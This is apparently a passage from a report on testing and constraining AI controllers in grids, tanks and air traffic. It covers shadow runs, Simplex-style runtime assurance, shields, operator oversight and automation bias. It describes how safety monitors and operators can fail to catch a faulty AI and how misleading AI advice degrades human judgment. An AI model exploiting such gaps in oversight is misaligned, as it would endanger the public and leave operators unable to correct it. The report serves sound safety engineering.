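The test covers only the few devices on the bench. CISA suggests using virtual copies of the controllers to speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. Passing doesn't establish how the adviser will handle messy live data from hundreds of sites.

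### Shadow mode and its blind spot

Shadow mode means running the adviser on live data while its outputs affect nothing. This shows how often the adviser would interrupt operators and how it handles late or missing readings. Archived data can hide such problems, since someone may have corrected a bad reading later. Keane and colleagues found that Bluebird's live feed needed its own processing because it differs from the archive in source and format. They propose issuing warnings when the data become stale or leave the operating domain, and comparing live values with archived ones for the same period.

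Even a good adviser can fail to meet the threshold of 299 clean overloads. One that errs once in 1,000 overloads, ten times better than the limit under test, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299. A return to an earlier stage is therefore weak evidence that the design is bad. Managers who treat it as a disgrace will tempt engineers to reclassify the error.

Shadow mode doesn't test how the adviser responds to the results of its own advice. Suppose that at 2 p.m. it proposes opening line B–C, but the operator raises generation near town C instead. At 2.10 the adviser receives readings from a grid where B–C is closed and the overload has gone. If the operator had followed the advice, town C would now be on a single line. However many months the shadow run lasts, it won't show what the adviser would propose in that situation.

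Shadow mode also hides faults that build up over several decisions. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes one contest program whose switching kept moving the grid away from its standard arrangement, which could have caused trouble in a longer run. In shadow mode, each of its proposals might have looked acceptable, because the operators' own actions would have reset the grid before the next proposal.

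Bluebird's live trials, planned for 2026, would test in part how the AI handles the consequences of its own instructions. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America*, describe a one-way feed of flight data from the control centre to the digital twin. There the AI instructs digital copies of the aircraft, and the researchers compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The copies obey the AI, so its earlier instructions affect the traffic it has to manage later. But in the twin's usual set-up, aircraft outside the AI's sector follow their real paths, so if the AI hands over a flight at the wrong height, no neighbouring controller turns another aircraft out of its way. *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, NATS's March 2026 update on the project, announces two engineering awards and gives no result from a live trial.

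A grid company could do something similar. At each live overload, it would copy the state of the grid into a simulator, apply the adviser's proposal to the copy, and let the copy run alongside the real grid until the end of the day. The simulated results would be most reliable in the first minutes, because after several hours the copy would depend more on the simulator than on live data.

### From advice to authority

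The adviser's proposals first have real consequences when operators begin to follow them. This stage should start at one desk, with a separate power-flow check and the old procedures still in force. Operators can try the adviser in a simulated control room beforehand. AZoM reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States has set up such a test bed, where grid operators can try AI tools without risk to customers. AZoM also describes a partnership to try tools from Amazon Web Services there. Neither announcement includes results.

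KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that the FAA is beginning the rollout of SMART, its new planning tool for air traffic managers, with a pilot project at three major airports around Washington. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of them, objected to using his constituents as "guinea pigs". The supplier's chief executive replied that a human always makes the decision. That reply is incomplete, as it would be for any advisory AI. Results from replay, simulation and shadow running, along with a published rule for stopping the pilot, would be a better answer to Beyer's objection.

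A pilot can show whether the tool's advice arrives in time and whether operators understand it. But people watch a new tool closely, so their behavior during a pilot doesn't show how they will treat the tool after a year of good suggestions.

The next step is to let the adviser open B–C by itself, but only on weekdays, in mild weather and with an operator ready to close the breaker again. Operators should be able to undo the action quickly. Tight conditions slow the collection of evidence. If only one overload in five meets them, 299 actions take two years.

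Operation Blue Skies, a British trial over the North Atlantic, is a good example of how to confine a live test, although its AI has no authority over aircraft. The AI predicts where flights will leave vapour trails that warm the climate, so that they can avoid those areas by changing altitude slightly. ATI, a British aerospace institute, says the changes will go through the normal air traffic channels, on about 20 to 40 test days in each of the next two winters. The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026) reports that Google contributes the AI research and Imperial College London will assess the results independently. A grid company loses the safeguard of independent assessment if it lets its supplier assess the trial.

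The adviser's authority should widen one condition at a time, so that engineers can tell which change caused a problem. Adding weekends is a small extension, but the A–B line is a new task in which an error could be much worse, so the adviser should go back to the simulator before that line is added. Even at this last step, the adviser will have been tested on the rarest events only in simulation.

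CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems. The shift supervisor should be able to lower the AI adviser's authority immediately, without approval, but raising it again should require a formal decision.

### Which changes require which tests

Any change to the adviser, its data or its surroundings can cancel some of the evidence. Owners often hear about such changes late, so CISA wants contracts to make suppliers explain how their products use AI and where the models run. Suppliers should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. CISA leaves it to the owner to decide which tests to repeat, and a schedule for the adviser might look like this:

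| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New line rating, within the range already tested | Confirm that the adviser received the new value |
| Operating-system or software-library update, same model | Replay, then hardware in the loop for timing |
| New meter or data format | Replay, hardware in the loop and a short shadow run |
| New line or power station | Simulator validation, then every step from the simulator onwards |
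| Retrained model, or a different model from the supplier | Every step |
| Correction to the simulator | Simulator validation and all simulator tests |
| New wording or layout of the advice | Trial with a few operators |

A supplier may replace the model and keep the product's name, so the contract should define a change by the model file rather than the advertised version. Models used in testing need the same care. Bluebird uses language models to write practice scenarios, and Keane and colleagues require separate evidence for each model, so a good result with GPT-5 would not count as evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

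Engineers can sometimes carry over part of an old record by comparing versions. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose 2,995 successes showed that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 overloads. If the two versions then agree on 2,995 fresh cases, they also disagree less than once in 1,000 cases, so the new version fails less than twice in 1,000. The confidence that both 1-in-1,000 limits hold may be as low as 90%. Testers only have to check that the two versions' answers match, so nobody has to mark them as right or wrong. The method suits small software updates. A retrained model is supposed to answer differently, so it needs its own tests.

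To be able to restore the previous version, the control room has to keep the old model file, the matching data-processing code, software libraries, settings, grid model and operating domain, and a record of which versions belong together. If the new version came with a new data format, the old model may process current readings incorrectly. Staff should rehearse the switch on test equipment and time it. The old version can also run in shadow mode for the first weeks after an update so that it is ready to take over.

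The old version also has to suit the present grid. A version from before the factory opened in town C can be used again, but not on weekday evenings. If a new line has since changed how power divides between the towns, no earlier version is valid, and the operators have to work without the adviser until a new version passes testing.

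## Independent limits on what the AI can do

No set of tests covers every situation the switching adviser will meet, and engineers have to repeat them all whenever they retrain it. Runtime assurance eases both problems by using a simpler, independent mechanism to check or override the AI while it operates. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this mechanism doesn't rely on knowledge of the AI's inner workings, so engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again whenever the AI changes. They also warn that it should add to some existing confidence in the AI, not replace it.

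The same arrangement can guard against the failure of a human controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without any information about the pilot's condition.

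### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out Simplex, the best-known form of runtime assurance, in a 2001 article. His later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a faster one is. They can still use the fast program if a small, proven checker stops it from adding, deleting or altering items and then confirms that its output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead.

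There is often no way to tell whether a command to a physical plant is the right one. The Simplex architecture therefore tests whether the plant could still be saved after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine. It has three parts: an advanced controller (here the AI), a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision rule that switches between them.

The rule depends on the difference between two sets of states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit now. It is recoverable if the trusted controller could take over in that state and keep the plant admissible from then on. In symbols, the recoverable set is:

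R = { x : s(t, x) is admissible for every t ≥ 0 }

Here s(t, x) is the state of the plant t minutes after the trusted controller takes over in state x. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no brakes can stop it in time.

Before each AI command is carried out, the decision rule predicts the plant's next state. If that state is in R, the command goes through. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over while the plant is still in R, and R is defined so that this controller can keep the plant there. As long as the predictions are right, a plant that starts in R never leaves it, however bad the AI's commands are.

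Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the second can handle.

### A tank that overflows at four metres

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 4.00 m. The level rises by at most 2 cm a minute, and the decision rule checks it once a minute. The trusted controller can only close the valve, which takes 10 minutes. To be safe, the engineers assume water enters at the full rate until the valve is fully closed.

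Closing the valve can add 20 cm, so every level up to 3.80 m is recoverable. But the level can rise another 2 cm before the next check, so the rule has to switch earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this margin, the fastest possible change multiplied by the time between checks, as a common technique. The switching level is:

4.00 − 0.02 × (10 + 1) = 3.78 m

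Suppose someone starts a second pump by mistake and doubles the inflow. The table shows the worst case, in which the reading is just too low to trigger the switch.

| | Inflow as assumed, 2 cm a minute | Inflow doubled, 4 cm a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Reading that leaves the AI in control | Just under 3.78 m | Just under 3.78 m |
| Next reading, when the valve starts to close | Just under 3.80 m | Just under 3.82 m |
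| Level when the valve has closed | Just under 4.00 m | 4.22 m, if the walls were high enough |

With the second pump running, the tank overflows about four and a half minutes after the valve starts to close and keeps spilling until the valve has closed. All the software worked as designed, but the proof assumed a lower maximum inflow, and the correct switching level had dropped to 3.56 m. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so a Simplex design made for the healthy plant may not work. A worn valve would have a similar effect. If it took 13 minutes to close, the level could reach 4.06 m even with the normal inflow.

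The rule can also include a check on the maximum inflow the engineers assumed. If the level rises by more than 2 cm between readings, the inflow must be higher than they allowed for, and the trusted controller should take over at once. This prevents the overflow if the second pump starts when the level is no higher than 3.56 m. If the pump starts when the level is above that, only a faster and separate safeguard, such as the independent pump trip, can prevent the overflow.

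### The trusted parts can fail too

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the AI cannot corrupt the trusted controller, that the trusted controller runs on time, and that it works under every fault the design claims to cover. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the decision rule or the trusted controller, the plant loses its protection. One remedy Sha mentions is to build the trusted controller into a separate chip that doesn't depend on the operating system.

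A decision rule that examines only new commands can also fail to detect that the AI has stopped responding. If the AI hangs with the inlet valve open, there is no new command to reject. The rule has to check the tank level at every cycle and switch to the fallback even when the AI sends no commands.

On a grid, finding a safe recovery may take complex software. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) drops the requirement for a verified backup controller. At each step, an unverified backup program proposes a sequence of commands meant to keep the plant safe if the AI were removed from control after its next command. If the decision rule finds the sequence safe, it lets the AI's command through and stores the sequence. If not, the plant follows the last sequence that passed. Safety depends on the decision rule and on starting with one safe sequence,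 so engineers have less to verify, but the check at each step is harder.

### Filters make the smallest change

Simplex replaces the AI's command completely. A filter changes it only as much as the limits require. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard form:

choose u to minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0 for every limit

Here u_AI is the command the AI wants, u is the command that reaches the equipment, and x is the plant's state. The numbers a and b describe how the command affects the distance to each limit in that state. If the AI's command already satisfies every limit, the minimum is zero and the command passes unchanged.

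Suppose the AI can relieve the overloaded A–C line by raising the output of a power station near town C. The line carries 400 MW and has a normal rating of 350 MW, so its load must fall by at least 50 MW. Each extra megawatt from the station takes two-thirds of a megawatt off the line. The limit is therefore (2/3)u − 50 ≥ 0, where u is the extra output in megawatts, so u must be at least 75. The filter would raise a 60 MW command from the AI to 75 MW and leave a 90 MW command unchanged.

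For a quantity that builds up over time, the filter has to act before the limit. Engineers use a barrier condition for this:

rate of change of the margin + k × margin ≥ 0

The margin is the distance left to the limit. Suppose the tank's valve responded instantly and k were 0.1 per minute. The filter would let the level rise by at most 1 cm a minute with 10 cm left, and by at most 0.5 cm a minute with 5 cm left, so the rise would slow as the water approached the limit. The real valve takes 10 minutes to close, so its filter would also have to predict the rise during closure, as Simplex does.

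### Shields remove choices

Breakers are either open or closed, so a filter can't adjust a breaker command slightly. A shield suits such choices better because it removes forbidden actions from the AI's options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. The shield can come before the AI and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the AI and replace any unsafe choice with a safe one. The AI may also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

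One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues find such rules by treating the problem as a game. The plant makes the worst move that the engineers' model allows, and the controller replies. The software works out every position from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule, and the shield blocks any action that could leave those positions. The game for the hot-water tank has only 602 states. If the real plant does something the model ruled out, the game counts it as a win for the controller, so the guarantee doesn't cover a doubled inflow here either.

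A shield is also easier to update than a trained model. As *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains, methods that build the rules into the AI's training have to repeat that work when the rules change, whereas a shield treats the finished AI as a black box. If a line gets a new rating, engineers can change the shield without retraining the model. But an AI trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues say a shield placed after the AI must stay active after training ends.

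### Google's cooling and Yokogawa's chemical plant

In 2016 Google began using AI to recommend cooling settings to its data-centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and asked whether the AI could do it. In 2018 Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

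Every five minutes, the AI takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards actions whose effects it is unsure of, then picks the one that saves the most energy within limits set by the operators. The AI runs in the cloud, and each data centre's local control system checks each command against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI violates a limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. Conventional rules can take over gradually to avoid sudden changes, and operators can end AI control at any time.

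Gamble and Gao report that direct control at first cut the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% compared with past performance, and by about 30% nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the saving from the AI's earlier recommendations at about 40%. The 30% and 40% figures may have different baselines, so they don't show that direct control saved less. But Google did accept a smaller saving by deliberately keeping the AI within a narrow operating range.

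Training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period. Google's local check applied the same limits whatever the model had learned, which is the main advantage of runtime assurance. The check did not guarantee that a new model would save energy.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial controls, tested a reinforcement-learning AI on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. Conventional automation could not manage the column, and experienced staff had set its valves by hand. According to Yokogawa (2023), the AI first ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, then adopted the AI permanently. Yokogawa's later case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says the AI is still in use.

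Yokogawa reports that the AI used 40% less steam and emitted 40% less carbon dioxide than manual control. The same model kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and after engineers modified the plant. These are the supplier's own figures, and its announcement has much more detail on the savings than on independent limits on the AI. A year without problems is also not strong evidence of safety. By the zero-failure rule, 840 hours without a failure supports a claim of less than one failure in 280 hours, and a full year supports a claim of less than one in about four months.

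Both cases involve one installation with a few measurable limits, such as a temperature or a liquid level. Such limits are less developed for control of a whole network. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) review AI in telecoms, where a newer mobile-network design called O-RAN lets control programs from different developers run side by side. One program may add radio capacity while another switches equipment off to save energy. Existing safeguards against such conflicts mostly follow fixed rules, and some undo a change only after service has got worse. Belter and Głąbowski found no general method of runtime assurance for a mixture of such programs.

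### Limits for a whole network

The tank's safety depends on one number, but a grid has many limits, and they can conflict. Suppose a shield for the overloaded A–C line requires every line to stay within its normal rating. Opening A–B or A–C would overload the other by putting all 900 MW on it, and doing nothing would leave A–C overloaded. The only switching choice the shield allows is opening B–C, so the AI contributes nothing to the decision.

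If another rule requires both towns to keep power after any one further fault, the shield has no permitted action left. Opening B–C is ruled out because a fault on A–C would then cut off town C. Raising the power station's output by 75 MW is also ruled out, because a fault on A–B would then put 825 MW on A–C. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit to relax first, and that is a judgement about risk that cannot be settled by proof.

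Recoverability is also harder to define. Suppose the AI has opened B–C and the trusted controller's only action is to close it again. While town B draws 600 MW, A–C can supply town C with up to 350 MW within its normal rating. But if town C draws more than 330 MW, closing B–C would push A–C above its 15-minute rating of 420 MW. Between 330 and 350 MW, nothing is overloaded, so a check of line ratings alone would not show that the trusted controller can no longer undo the AI's action safely.

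Approvals can go out of date too. Belter and Głąbowski propose that the system store the assumptions behind each approved action and check it again if one of them changes. The approval for opening B–C might hold only while town C draws less than 330 MW and no neighbour has switched a nearby line. They offer an initial architecture but have not yet tested it. Until such methods have a track record, the practical answer is to give the AI only those actions whose limits engineers can state, which may include operating one breaker under fixed conditions but does not include controlling a whole region.

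### When control keeps changing hands

If the AI tends to keep the tank full, it may fill it to 3.78 m, have control taken away, regain control when the level falls to 3.77 m and start filling again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out equipment and interrupt other parts of the system. On a grid, opening and closing a line every few minutes would also disturb the flows that other controllers manage.

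The simplest way to prevent chatter is to set a lower level for returning control to the AI than for taking it away. If the AI regains control only below 3.50 m, the level takes at least 14 minutes to return to 3.78 m. A latched design keeps the trusted controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Filters avoid most chatter because they correct gradually, but they need more computation.

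These fixes stop the rapid switching but don't remove its cause. An AI that repeatedly pushes the plant to its limit has a poor policy or the wrong objective. The control room should count the interventions and reduce the AI's authority if they become frequent.

### What caution costs

A cautious limit can remove the savings that justified using the AI. In the tank, switching at 3.78 m leaves 22 cm, or 5.5% of the height, unused. Much of this comes from assuming full inflow until the valve has closed. If tests showed that the inflow falls steadily during closure, only half as much water would enter in that time, and the switching level could rise to 3.88 m. A valve that closed in two minutes would allow 3.94 m even with the original assumption, so better equipment can recover lost space without weakening the guarantee.

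The system can also calculate the limit from current conditions. If the inflow is only 1 cm a minute and cannot increase quickly, the tank can safely fill to 3.89 m. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) builds the recoverable region while the system runs, because the practical value of Simplex depends on how cautious that region is. A limit calculated this way depends more on measurements. If the second pump starts after the system has raised the limit, the overflow will be worse than under the fixed rule.

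An overly cautious safety mechanism can also lead people to switch it off. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to limit the system to acting only in the last 1.5 seconds. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Control-room staff may also switch off a mechanism that keeps closing a valve unnecessarily, so engineers should measure false interventions before they install it.

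### The same bad reading

Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 20 cm too low. When it shows 3.78 m, the true level is 3.98 m, and the tank will overflow about a minute after the valve starts to close. The AI and the decision rule both act correctly on the reading they have. Google's two layers of checks have separate limits, but Gamble and Gao do not say that the layers use separate sensors.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that its readings are within a reasonable range. A sensor that is consistently wrong by 20 cm would pass both checks, so the decision rule also needs a second sensor of a different kind, such as a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, with its own connection. If the two disagree by more than a few centimetres, the rule should use the higher level and request maintenance.

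The trusted controller's response to a sensor failure should depend on whether its own action needs that sensor. Closing the tank's inlet needs no level reading, so it remains a safe response to overfilling, though the tank may eventually run dry. The F-16 system has to disengage if a system it relies on fails, because with the wrong attitude reading it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The switching adviser is closer to the F-16 case, because if the flow readings are unreliable, neither opening nor closing B–C is known to be safe. The mechanism should then block further AI commands, leave the breakers as they are and alert the operator.

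## The operator as a check on the AI

A mechanism that blocks the switching adviser and alerts the operator is useful only if the operator can then resolve the problem. Requiring the operator to approve each command has the same limitation. In both cases, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, have time to respond and the authority to overrule the AI, and then act.

Suppose line A–C is overloaded again and the adviser recommends opening B–C, as it has correctly done 40 times before. This time a storm is moving towards A–C, and the adviser receives current weather readings but no forecast. If lightning hits A–C after B–C opens, town C loses power. It would be better to leave B–C closed and raise the output of the power station near town C by 75 MW.

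| The operator | In this case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Realises that this proposal differs from the previous 40 | The storm is on another screen, and the proposal looks the same as always |
| Understands | Sees that town C would depend on the line in the storm's path | The adviser's display shows only line loads, which all look fine |
| Has time | Has about six minutes left to decide | Other alarms use them up |
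| Has authority | May reject the proposal alone | Company rules require a supervisor's consent |
| Acts | Orders the extra 75 MW | Rejects the proposal and does nothing else, so A–C keeps heating |

Managers can settle who has authority with a written rule, but the other conditions depend on how people behave when they work with a machine that is usually right.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why such checks fail is much older than today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued from process plants and aircraft cockpits, in five steps:

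1. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators keep the rest, which often includes abnormal conditions.
2. In normal running, the operators mostly watch. Experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
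3. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
4. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them. The company installed the computer because it decides better than a person, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.
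5. Taking over requires an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the plant can do. Operators' manual skills also fade, which matters most when the AI fails and they have to take over.

The fifth step is a serious problem for the overloaded line. The rating on A–C lasts 15 minutes, and an operator who starts without knowing the state of the grid could spend all that time working it out. The fourth step applies more to demand forecasts than to switching proposals, which the operator can check with a power-flow calculation.

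Bainbridge supports the argument with small studies and observations, and allows for exceptions, such as operators who get regular practice at thinking about the plant because they deal with frequent alarms. If a control room has 50 overloads a year and five operators share them, each handles about ten. A better AI adviser that prevented most of these overloads would leave the operators with less practice, which is why Bainbridge suspects that the most successful automation needs the most operator training.

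### Following bad advice

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias from aviation and monitoring tasks with older automation, and from AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A control room risks the same behaviour if operators can accept a proposal with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

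*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, discusses measuring this bias by counting the cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. This is better than counting all wrong decisions, because the operator might have made the same mistakes without the AI. If an operator's first choice is right in 20 overloads where the AI is wrong, and the operator switches to the AI's answer in six of them, the rate is 30%.

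Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes the bias worse, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy, which suggests that time pressure may reduce the bias.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers at Ohio State University describe their experiment on remote patient monitoring, a job that resembles control-room work. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Some cases came without AI, while others included an AI-generated prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI-generated notes that highlighted relevant data,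 or both.

Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% implies that their ratings no longer separated the two kinds of patient, and a larger loss implies that they worried more about patients who were not having emergencies than about those who were. Without AI, nurses easily handled many of the cases that had the most misleading predictions.

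An average can hide this damage. If one prediction in ten were of the worst kind and the rest were of the best, average performance would still rise by 43%, using the midpoints of those ranges (a loss of 108% and a gain of 60%). A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the system.

Most of the participants were students, and experienced operators might do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that people from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training can reduce the risk. But the academy also selects the people it trains, so selection may explain part of the difference. The Ohio State researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. A control room would have to test its own operators to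 find out which of them will.

### Losing track of the plant

Even an operator who follows only good advice can lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, its controller opens the inlet valve a little wider and the level stays constant. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual movements of their own controls.

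The early experiments she cites do not show that more automation always reduces awareness. In one, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They reported planning more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot gave them time to think. Another experiment found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. These results suggest that automation helps most when the operator has the most to do.

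Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a recent chess experiment in which about 300 players from 55 countries received highly accurate AI support. An "action signal" showed players what to do, while an "attention signal" only marked a position as deserving careful thought. According to INSEAD Knowledge's article of the same title, the action signal improved the immediate move more, but the attention signal also led to stronger play in the moves that followed. One participant admitted getting "lazy" and trusting the action signals without calculating.

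The experiment involved good advice given to chess players, whose decisions carry lower stakes than those of grid operators. Still, it suggests that the adviser should sometimes flag a problem before proposing a solution. For example, "Check how town C gets its power" would direct the operator to the risk that the adviser cannot assess.

### Students in a simulated chemical plant

The most relevant control-room experiment studied alarm handling. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering master's students with an average age of 25, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 of them.

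The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms that filtered out less critical messages, and the third also had its procedures on screen. The fourth had all this plus an AI that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps. The difference between the third and fourth groups therefore shows what the AI added:

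| Scenario | Better with the AI | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails, few alarms | Reaction time, recovery time, overall performance, number of alarms | Error rate, consequences |
| Nitrogen supply fails, few alarms | Reaction time, recovery time, overall performance, number of alarms, consequences | Error rate |
| Reactor may overheat, alarm flood | None of the main outcomes | Reaction time, error rate, consequences |

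The improvements in reaction and recovery time are very unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.001). In the alarm flood, the only clear difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The experiment had about 21 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no support for relying on such a tool during an alarm flood, when operators most need help. The paper's discussion credits the AI with faster recovery in all three scenarios, although the third had no valid measure of recovery time.

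Simply filtering the alarms may have helped more in the flood, where the second group made fewer errors than the first (p = 0.034). However, Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on that pair of groups, so one or two results below 0.05 would be expected by chance.

None of the four arrangements included deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment measured how well the AI helped the operator without testing the operator's ability to check its advice.

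Neither of two nuclear studies from 2026 tested an AI adviser with licensed operators. *NuHF Claw* (2026) tested an AI agent that supports operators through shutdown procedures on a full simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, but with only three graduate students. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) had 41 trained participants, 33 of them licensed operators, but it tested a way to measure operators' awareness, not an AI adviser. Teams of two or three worked on a simulated tube rupture while eye trackers and plant logs recorded their behaviour. An experiment that gave licensed crews both right and wrong AI advice, and measured their awareness in this way, would be much more informative than either study.

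### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the control room installs an AI detector that looks for signs of a developing overload once a minute and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the operators get 432 false alarms. If one real event happens in the month and the detector catches it, the share of alarms that are real is:

1 / (1 + 0.01 × 43,200) = 1 / 433

A supplier can truthfully say that a detector is right 99% of the time even if operators spend almost 22 hours a month investigating its false alarms, at three minutes each. CISA warns that AI alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

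The detector would nevertheless look acceptable under industry guidance. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, and ISA-18.2, the American standard, both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator. That is 144 a day, and the detector adds only 14. Ten such detectors would use up nearly all of the allowance. These limits concern how many alarms a person can handle, so a system can meet them even if nearly every alarm is false. The floods of 1,000 alarms an hour that Kroposki describes are about 167 times the manageable rate.

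For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 43,200 checks, or 0.0023%. The alarm could sound only when the detector finds a problem in two consecutive minutes. If false alarms were independent, there would then be about four a month. But a faulty sensor is usually still faulty a minute later, and if half of the false alarms persist, 216 a month remain. Waiting for the second check also takes one of the 15 minutes the operator has in a real emergency. Raising the detector's threshold also reduces false alarms, but makes the detector miss more real events.

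In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) added a limit on alarms to a later contest in the simulated-grid series. Each program had to alert an operator in advance when it had low confidence in its own actions. Every alert used part of a limited budget of the operator's attention, so a program that warned about everything would exhaust it. Buyers could set one shared budget for all the AI tools on an operator's desk, because each supplier will otherwise treat the operator's whole attention as available.

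### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation can expose a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants followed the AI's prediction even when the highlighted data contradicted it. It reports that the notes had very little influence compared with the recommendation, which appeared as a solid red bar.

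*Don't be Fooled* (2024) found, in an experiment with 160 people, that incorrect explanations attached to correct advice reduced the performance of people and AI together and taught people faulty reasoning that affected their later work. For example, an operator might repeatedly read that the adviser opens line B–C because A–C is old, when the real reason is how power divides between the lines. That operator may later open the wrong line when working without the AI.

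Some kinds of information are better at helping people judge when to follow AI advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how people used AI advice before and after an extra display feature was available. Seeing the AI's confidence or answering questions that made them reflect on the suggestion helped them follow right advice and reject wrong advice. When they saw the AI's past performance instead, they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to control-room work and reached the conclusion in their title, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*.

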